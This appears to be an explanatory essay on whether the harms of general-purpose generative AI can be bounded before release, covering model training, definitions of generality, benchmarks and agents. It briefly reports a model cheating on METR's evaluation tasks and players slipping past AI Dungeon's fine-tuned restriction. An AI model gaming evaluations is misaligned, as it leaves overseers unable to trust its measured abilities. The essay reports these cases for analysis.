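# General-purpose generative AI and the difficulty of bounding its harms in advance

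## Generative models and the argument in five premises

Generative artificial intelligence is the branch of AI that produces new material, such as text, images, video, sound and computer code. Its basic component is the generative model, which is trained to produce data that resembles its training data. Midjourney generates images, Sora generates video, and the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude generate text. ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public in November 2022. Besides conversing with language models, people now use them to write and repair software, analyse scientific data and operate computers. Related models guide some robots.

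This breadth is useful, but it also raises a safety question. The maker of a kettle knows what people will do with it and can estimate how often it will scald someone. People disagree about whether the developer of a language model can do anything similar before release, and following that disagreement requires a rough understanding of how such a model is made.

### How a language model is made and used

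A single language model can translate text, write programs and run them on a server. Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a model to translate a product description from English into French. The translation is good, so the owner asks for a program that will translate all the descriptions in the catalogue, then tells the model to log in to the shop's server, run the program and publish the French pages.

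The model is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers. Text enters as numbers, and each layer transforms the output of the layer before it. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. The model learns only through changes to its weights. Developers find good values for the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than a hundred experts, describes these stages.

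The first stage is pre-training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train the network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

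A network trained to predict the next word also learns to translate, without anyone writing rules of French grammar. The training text contains bilingual websites and phrasebooks, and the network will better predict a French sentence that follows its English original if its weights capture something of how the two languages correspond. The base model, which this stage produces, is still awkward to use. Given the shop owner's request, it might translate the text or write a second request in the same style, since both are plausible continuations.

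Developers address this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, often requests paired with good answers. After fine-tuning, the model usually does what a request asks. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may reflect which of two answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can come from an automatic check, such as running a program the model has written to see whether it passes a set of tests. Many recent models have also learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

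However, a score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A translation program could pass every test and still garble the accents in product names if no test included an accent. Bengio and colleagues cite this mismatch between the training objective and the real goal as one reason developers have difficulty predicting how a model will behave.

After training, the user steers the model with a prompt, the text or other input that the model receives. The shop owner can move from translation to programming by changing only the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. This is a large part of why people can put a model to uses that its developers never considered. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, cautions that some applications still need fine-tuning, new data or substantial engineering. It adds that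 a task may be new to the user but closely resemble material from pre-training. A French product description is surely such a task.

So far the model has only produced text. Publishing the pages requires an agent, which is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions toward a goal over many steps. The software around the model, called scaffolding, puts the owner's instruction and a list of permitted commands into the prompt. The model writes one of these commands, such as one to list the files on the server. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the prompt. The model then uses that result to write its next command, and the loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or the scaffolding stops it.

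If a chatbot mistranslates a word, nothing happens until a person uses the translation. But if the model is running as an agent and writes a mistaken command, the scaffolding may delete half the catalogue while the owner is away. Bengio and colleagues regard agents as a heightened risk because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. Agents also complicate testing, because the same weights can do very different things in a chat window and with access to the server. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that evidence about one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered. Specialists therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

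Developers must also decide who gets the weights. If the weights are closed, they stay on the developer's computers and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, run them privately and train them further. This greatly helps researchers and companies that cannot afford to train their own model, but the developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that decentralised distribution makes it harder to track where a model has gone and what people do with it, and so to identify all its risks. The framework covers only misuse and accidents, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases the danger of losing control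 of AI.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of these systems tend to conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the systems are general-purpose, which means roughly that they perform many distinct tasks competently, including tasks their makers did not build them for. The second is that nobody can bound their harms in advance, which would mean setting a justified upper limit, before release, on how likely or how large a harm could be.

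A system's generality is separate from how well it does the few dangerous things it can do. If a model with no tools could translate, write code and discuss any subject, all at the level of a fairly good school pupil, its developers could never list its uses. They could still be confident that it would not help anyone do much damage, because anyone capable of serious damage could manage better without it.

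OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight language model released in 2025, is a real case that supports the same conclusion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its developers tried to estimate its marginal risk in biology and cybersecurity, meaning the harm it would add beyond what existing tools already make possible, and judged it small. The study does not present this estimate as a firm upper limit on harm, and it would be wrong to treat it as one.

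Most of the study's tests were harmless stand-ins for key steps in an attack, and it describes its estimates as noisy. It also warns that a series of releases could together bring the field to a dangerous level, even if each adds little.

The harm a program causes can be hard to bound even when the program is not general-purpose. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine and may do almost nothing else. Its harm is hard to bound because of how it spreads, since its author has little idea how many machines it will reach or what they will be running. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, notes that worms caused billions of dollars in damage.

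People connect the two claims mostly because generality makes checking harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study that draws on policing, contrasts a general-purpose system with an image classifier, which either names the right category or does not. A general-purpose system produces arguments, analyses and judgements, which have no equivalent standard of correctness, and no overall test can be assumed to reveal its open-ended set of possible harms. This is a reason to worry about generality, but further premises are needed to show that no one could establish a limit to the harms.

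### The argument

The argument, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. Advanced generative models are, or will become, general-purpose.
2. What such a system can do and be used for cannot be fully listed before release.
3. Tests before release cannot show that severe failures are rare enough.
4. Some of the unlisted or untested behaviour could do harm on a large scale.
5. Safeguards, institutions and physical bottlenecks do not reliably cap that harm.

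Therefore the harms are hard to bound in advance.

The first premise mainly supports the second, and each premise after the first rules out a way to avoid the conclusion. If developers had a complete list of what a system could do, they could check the items one at a time. Without a list, they might still test a large sample of the system's behaviour and infer that severe failures are rare, but the third premise denies this inference. Frequent failures would matter less if they were all small, which is why the argument needs the fourth premise. Something outside the system might also limit the harm. If the shop's server makes a backup every night, for example, the owner can lose at most a day's work on the catalogue, whatever the agent does. The fifth premise is that nothing outside the system reliably limits the large harms.

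The conclusion is only that the harms are hard to bound, so someone could still succeed in bounding them, perhaps for particular harms or systems. The argument is also not a prediction of disaster, since a developer's inability to put a ceiling on a harm does not show that the harm is likely. The premises include no claims about consciousness, malice or human extinction.

Among those who broadly accept the argument, Bengio and colleagues come closest to reporting its premises as findings. They write that testing before release cannot anticipate every kind of failure, that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances against specific harmful behaviours, and that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, the journalist Derek Thompson concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal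 technology, because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks real danger is considerably closer than it was in 2023 and acknowledges that there may be risks he has not considered. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, after which assurances about what it cannot do would become unreliable.

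Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed criticism of the argument. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology that people can and should keep under control. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they grant that AI's social effects are unpredictable, but hold that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They therefore accept the first premise and much of the second, and reject the fifth. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects the argument on the broader grounds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and call for less sweeping remedies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball dismisses the idea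 that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry, but that claim is much stronger than any of the five premises.

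## What "general-purpose" means

Premise 1 of the argument is that advanced generative models are, or will become, general-purpose. People use that term in different ways. Engineers usually mean that one system does many jobs. The European Union has a legal category of the same name. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, and many readers take the phrase as a cautious term for machines as intelligent as people. Some systems fit one of these meanings but not another, so it matters which one premise 1 relies on.

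### Breadth of tasks

Bengio and colleagues call a model or system general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, rather than specialising in one function or domain. Their examples of tasks include producing text, images, video and audio, and performing actions on a computer. They don't specify how well it must perform them, so a system that translated, summarised and programmed at a mediocre level would qualify.

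Bengio and colleagues give no rule for counting tasks under this definition. Translating into French and translating into German might be two tasks or one. Almost any program can look broad if its work is divided finely enough. A pocket calculator can add millions of different pairs of numbers, for example, but nobody thinks that makes it general-purpose. The problem hardly matters for a large language model, since translating a menu and repairing a program are different tasks on any sensible count. It matters more for some of the harder cases below.

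### The legal category

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

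The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation but left this definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, changes the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds two definitions concerning company size. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

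A company cannot easily tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

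The number of operations is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23). The Commission likes this measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but calls it an imperfect proxy for generality, and its own examples support that. A model trained only to transcribe speech might pass the test by producing text and using ten times the threshold, but it would still fall outside the category because transcription is all it does well. The definition takes precedence over the test, so a model below the threshold also falls inside the category if it turns out to be broad.

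The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because it decided that the smaller models among its reference examples did not represent those the law should cover. Universities and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research. That is a sensible reason to reduce paperwork for academics, but it is unrelated to the point at which a model becomes general-purpose.

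The Commission used a proxy because it judged that the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose were too varied to list precisely. This does not establish premise 2, which concerns listing what one particular system can do, but it shows that a regulator with a strong incentive to write a checklist decided against it.

### General-purpose technologies

The economists' term comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving for a long time. It also makes invention more productive in the industries that use it, which gives its producers a reason to improve it further. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners had arranged their machines around one steam-driven shaft. Electric motors let them put each machine where the work required it, and much of the gain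 in output came from redesigning the factory.

The term "general-purpose technology" describes a technology's role in an economy over decades, not the abilities of a single device. A particular electric motor may only ever turn one fan. AI could likewise become a general-purpose technology through thousands of narrow programs that each do one task, such as reading X-rays or catching card fraud. But a very versatile model would not transform any industry if its developer never released it. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of AI with electricity is a claim about the economy, so a reader could accept it without believing that any one model has an open-ended set of abilities.

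Timing is also a problem, because economists can establish that a technology is general-purpose after it has spread, while Premise 1 is part of an argument about what developers can know before release.

### Human-level general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Two research groups have tried to make this measurable, and they use different kinds of scores.

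In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) grade AI systems on performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th. Systems are also classed as either narrow or general, and a general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging", the lowest level of general AI, which is roughly on a par with an unskilled person. They classed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a narrow virtuoso.

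*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures, as a percentage, how close an AI system comes to the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both.

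A total of this kind can hide large differences between systems. A system with full marks in seven abilities and none in three scores 70%, and so does a system that scores 70% in every ability, though the two would probably fail at different tasks. A level on a grid has a similar weakness, because it summarises performance on most tasks and leaves out the exceptions. Neither score helps much with premise 1, which is about abilities that nobody thought to choose, because both groups compare a system with a person on abilities chosen beforehand.

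### Hard cases

A Go program is narrow on any of these definitions that applies to a single system. The European Commission also considers chess and video-game models narrow, however much computation their training took. DeepMind later used a single training method, AlphaZero, to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played Go could not play chess. A fairly general method therefore produced only narrow networks. Premise 1 has to be about trained systems, since those are what people release and use.

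Whether AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, counts as general-purpose depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues count it because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules will bind, and designing ring-shaped protein fragments called cyclic peptides. Under the Commission's test, it would generally not qualify because it does not generate language, or pictures from text, though the Commission allows exceptions. Morris and colleagues classified its predecessor, AlphaFold, as narrow AI.

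The number of tasks a protein model performs depends on who is counting. A biochemist would count several distinct tasks, while everyone else would count one task about molecules. The range of uses is more informative than the number of tasks. Researchers found uses for these models beyond the prediction they were trained for, but all of them stayed within molecular biology, so an examiner looking for dangerous uses would at least know which field to search.

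Image generators are general-purpose by Bengio and colleagues' definition, and may be under the Act. The Commission concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but reasons that they can produce a wide range of pictures and so serve a wide range of tasks. Varied pictures could all serve one purpose, though. A better reason is that people use the pictures for different ends, from advertisements to forged evidence. By contrast, the Commission would exclude a model that composes songs from written prompts if that is all it does well, although a song can serve as an advertisement too. These borderline decisions seem to rest on a judgement about which products deserve attention, and such a judgement is probably unavoidable in a law.

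### A chatbot with one job

Many companies take a general model and confine it to a single job. Bengio and colleagues mention a company designing a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. Suppose an airline does this and wants the chatbot to answer only questions about refunds.

The underlying model is still general-purpose under the Act, because the way a company sells or packages it is irrelevant. The chatbot is harder to classify. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes" (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Whether the chatbot qualifies therefore depends on what it could do, regardless of what the airline wants it to do.

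That depends on how the airline enforces the restriction. If its programmers allow the model only to choose among forty prewritten replies, customers will never see anything else, and the system has one purpose. If they only add a prompt telling the model to discuss nothing but refunds, the model keeps its other abilities, and a customer may be able to use them by writing a persuasive message. The software around a model can also widen the system's range. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, from the newsletter joiningdots, argues that tools and oversight can make a system more general than the model inside it.

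AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, shows how weakly fine-tuning can restrict a model. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for fantasy role-playing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that players who found the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them a back door into GPT-3. A reviewer who judged the product by its name, advertising and fine-tuning would have classed it as a fantasy storytelling game.

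Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the game had the full range of GPT-3's abilities. This may be a slight overstatement, because fine-tuning can weaken some skills and they do not report comparing the game with GPT-3. It is enough here that fine-tuning changed what the model usually did but left many of its abilities available to players.

### Generality and danger

None of these definitions measures danger. Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, report that a drug-design model, with its toxicity objective reversed, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of predicted molecules. The model was specialised and could not do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act's general-purpose category.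 A government that monitored only general-purpose models would miss it.

A technology can have a very wide range of uses and still have a firm limit on some of its harms. An electrical socket will power a lamp, a drill or a machine that nobody has invented yet, but a fuse caps the current through the wiring whatever is plugged in. The fuse does not prevent injuries from the appliances themselves. Premise 5 is that nothing comparable reliably caps the large harms of AI.

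Generality does make dangers harder to find. The drug-design model proposed molecules, so anyone looking for the worst it could do had a short list to consider, with harmful molecules at the top. Yet Urbina and colleagues admit that they had not considered the danger until a conference invited them to talk about how their technology might be misused. If specialists can overlook the most obvious misuse of a tool with one function, it is hard to be confident that the developers of a language model will anticipate every misuse.

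### The meaning that premise 1 needs

Premise 1 supports premise 2, that nobody can fully list a system's capabilities and uses before release. Premise 2 does not require human-level intelligence, though that would be more than enough, since a machine as versatile as an educated adult could surely do things its makers never wrote down. The largest version of GPT-3 got about one in five three-digit additions wrong, by the figures that Ganguli and colleagues cite, yet players of AI Dungeon still used it in ways the game's makers had not planned. Showing that today's models fall short of human intelligence therefore does not weaken premise 1.

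Breadth alone, on the other hand, is too weak a criterion. Software with five hundred built-in functions would be broad by most people's standards, but its developers could check the functions one by one. Premise 1 requires a system that also competently performs tasks its makers did not build it for.

European lawmakers had not planned for this kind of breadth when they began work on the AI Act. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain that the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 relied heavily on each system's intended purpose, an idea borrowed from product safety law. The purpose helped determine whether a system counted as high-risk, and so which safety requirements it had to meet. GPT-3, released ten months earlier, had no intended purpose. Lawmakers had to add provisions for general-purpose systems while negotiating the bill, and Boine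 and Rolnick, writing before the final text existed, thought the additions fitted badly with a law built around end uses.

Ganguli and colleagues tested language models of the GPT-3 type as recommendation systems, a job usually done by specialised software. Larger models performed better, with minimal effort from the researchers and very little of the usual data. The result surprised the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, a company that builds such models.

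Every tool has uses its maker never intended, and this alone does not make a tool impossible to assess. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, for example, but the surprising uses of a screwdriver all depend on its being hard, thin and about as long as a hand. A safety inspector can measure those properties and get a fair idea of the worst that someone could do with it. Nobody has found a comparably short set of measurements for a language model that would predict, for instance, that it will recommend films and write working code but will not help with a burglary. The difference is one of degree, and it could shrink if researchers learned to predict abilities better.

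In this sense premise 1 is a fairly modest claim, and it does not establish premise 2 on its own. A model's designers may never have meant it to recommend films, but may still discover that it can by testing it before release, and then add the ability to their list. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that they cannot finish the list in time.

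## How narrow generative models became general ones

In 2019 a website called This Person Does Not Exist showed visitors a new computer-generated face each time they reloaded the page. The pictures were often flawless, but the model behind the site could produce only faces. Its developers had trained it only on portraits, and its only input was a list of random numbers, so users could not request another subject.

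Premise 1 requires a system that competently performs tasks its makers did not build it for, and few generative models of that time came close. Most language software was just as narrow. Developers built separate models to translate, answer questions and summarise (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*). Within a few years, a single model did all three tasks and many others.

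### Predicting every kind of text

The change began when developers stopped training models on examples of one task and started training them on text of every kind. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, only to predict the next token in text from millions of web pages. People on internet forums often end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a one-line summary. When OpenAI's researchers typed those letters after a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked from the article at random, but a model trained only to continue text could now produce them, a task that had previously needed its own software.

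Learning to predict text teaches a network many skills because people produce text in so many activities. Suppose a web page contains the sum "37 + 45 =", followed by the answer as a single token. A network that has learned only that some two-digit number comes next might spread its probability evenly over all ninety of them, giving the right answer a probability of 1/90, for a penalty of about 4.5. A network that can add might give it 0.99, for a penalty of 0.01. Training therefore favours weights that can add, even though addition was never set as a goal. In the same way, it favours weights that capture the rules of chess and the layout of a legal contract. The network uses the same weights for all of these, so something learned from one kind of text can help with another. For example, a network that handles dates well will predict history books, invoices and train timetables better.

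The same calculation shows why a model learns some skills better than others. The training algorithm reduces the average penalty over all the text. If only one token in a million is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers that average by less than 0.000005, so rare skills get very little training. A network can also do well on common sums by memorising them. GPT-3's errors in three-digit addition are what we would expect from this. This explains why broad text trains many skills, but not which skills a particular model will have or how large it must be to have them.

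### From examples to instructions

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In 2020 its developers showed that a user could set it a task by typing a few examples. Giving a model a new job had previously taken a training run and a set of labelled examples, often thousands of them. To sort customer complaints with GPT-3, someone could type three complaints, each followed by "delivery", "quality" or "price", then add a fourth with no label, and the model would usually label it sensibly. This is called in-context learning, and the model retains nothing from it once the prompt is gone.

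Some of this "learning" may consist of the model using knowledge it already had. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 answered 64% of a standard set of trivia questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71% with them. A few sample questions cannot teach a model facts such as the capital of Mongolia, so the examples must mostly have made clear what kind of answer was wanted.

Instruction tuning made examples in the prompt largely unnecessary, because a model trained on some kinds of instructions learned to follow other kinds. For FLAN (2021), Google researchers rewrote more than sixty existing datasets as plain instructions with answers and fine-tuned a language model on them. For each training run, they held back every dataset of one type, such as translation, and then tested the model on that type. It did much better than the same model without the tuning, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25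 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

A year later, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3, but tuning had made its abilities much easier to use. OpenAI used similar methods to build ChatGPT.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved performance as well as access. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training, with no worked solutions to copy, raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The method depends on an automatic check, which is easy to write for a competition problem but hard for a eulogy or a research plan. Since developers began to rely on this method, their models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming.

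### From answers to actions

Tools again widened the range of tasks models could do. A model that can write commands or move a mouse pointer can use software that other people wrote for other purposes, without its developers adding a function for each program. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model filling in tax forms, updating customer records, laying out circuit boards and testing websites. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

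Agents are also harder to measure than chatbots. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in June, depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). The horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). METR considered neither number robust, though even the lower one is longer than a working day.

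### One ability or many?

If all these skills rest on one underlying ability, a developer could measure that ability and infer a good deal about the rest, but if they are separate, the developer would have to test each one. Psychologists have argued over a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this.

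Researchers now apply Spearman's idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column so that its variance is 1. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. With five benchmarks, the total variance is 5. The best weighted sum would capture one-fifth of it if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

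*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first factor accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for human mental tests.

The first factor still captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%, when Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so without this correction any two benchmarks will look related if the sample covers several years. Other samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and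 Gignac put the figure at 65.6%, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews alongside competing figures.

The correlation is real, but its cause is disputed. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive, and Ilić and Gignac themselves preferred to speak of achievement rather than intelligence. Krakauer points out that the models learn from overlapping text and that companies work to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Differences in funding would also contribute to the correlation, because a laboratory with ten times the budget will probably build a model that is better at both law and chemistry, even if the two skills have nothing in common inside the network.

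The choice of benchmarks matters too. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% figure partly as a sign that the popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one of them, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid any box that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 when they saw the boxes as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures in one version, and 0.99 once the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Several other models scored close to zero on the harder picture version. These results would have been hard to predict from ten benchmarks whose scores all rise and fall together.

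Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues had earlier used three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) to describe 29 models, though *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that the fit fell below the usual standard in social science. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds correlations between tests with similar content that this factor doesn't explain.

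Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the four models released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. This would fit the history, since training on checkable answers should improve some skills more than others. However, four models are far too few to show a trend, and Krakauer says the sample cannot confirm a second factor.

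Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the five benchmarks carry almost equal weight in that factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks of similar variance, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pattern within the average is more interesting because the subtraction does not force it. Hard mathematics goes with graduate science, and simple arithmetic goes with programming.

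The safest conclusion is that commonly used benchmarks share a strong general factor, but that sizeable differences between specific skills remain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a recent example. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a combined index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software alone. Premise 1 doesn't require a general factor, because a model with a thousand unrelated skills would also be general-purpose. A very strong factor would help anyone trying to limit harms, because a few tests could then stand in for many.

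### Video and robots

All the benchmarks in those studies consist largely of text and code. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a video model would become general in the way language models had. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they told it to turn the edges black and make everything else fade away. They examined 18,384 videos across 69 tasks, judging 62 of the tasks by eye and scoring seven numerically. Google had trained the model to generate video and, except for removing visual noise, had not explicitly trained it for any of the visual tasks.

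Veo 3 could do many of these tasks to some degree. On small mazes, it found a legal path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about six months earlier. Specialist software was still better. For example, Veo 3's best score for edge detection in ten attempts was 0.77, while the leading dedicated program scores 0.90.

Some of these results may overstate the model's ability. Ten attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is right. Google's service also passes each prompt through a language model before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this language model solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one symmetry task, the best prompt scored 64 percentage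 points higher than the worst, so a tester who chose a bad prompt would have concluded that the model could barely do the task.

Language models have begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

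The results were strangely uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its destination. But in 90 episodes, the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

These were simulations, but people have also used the earlier GPT-6 Astra with real machines. Astra briefly led a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of those built by specialist companies, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. But it stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which rules out most practical jobs. OpenAI had promoted the model mainly for work on computers. Its skill with robot arms became widely known only in the weeks after its release, when an OpenAI employee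 and then many others posted demonstrations. OpenAI may have known earlier, but roboticists outside the company were surprised.

### The pace of change

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 give an idea of how fast the models have improved. The benchmark began as 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians, some of which can take an expert weeks, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI published two of the problems as samples and tested models on the other 48. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

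GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, fourteen months after the tier appeared. 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI systems had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch declared it saturated.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 12 problems were corrected and 7 removed in June 2026. The faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but not by much. A score of 5% on 48 problems is two or three correct answers. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been unanswerable, three correct answers on the remaining 29 would be about 10%.

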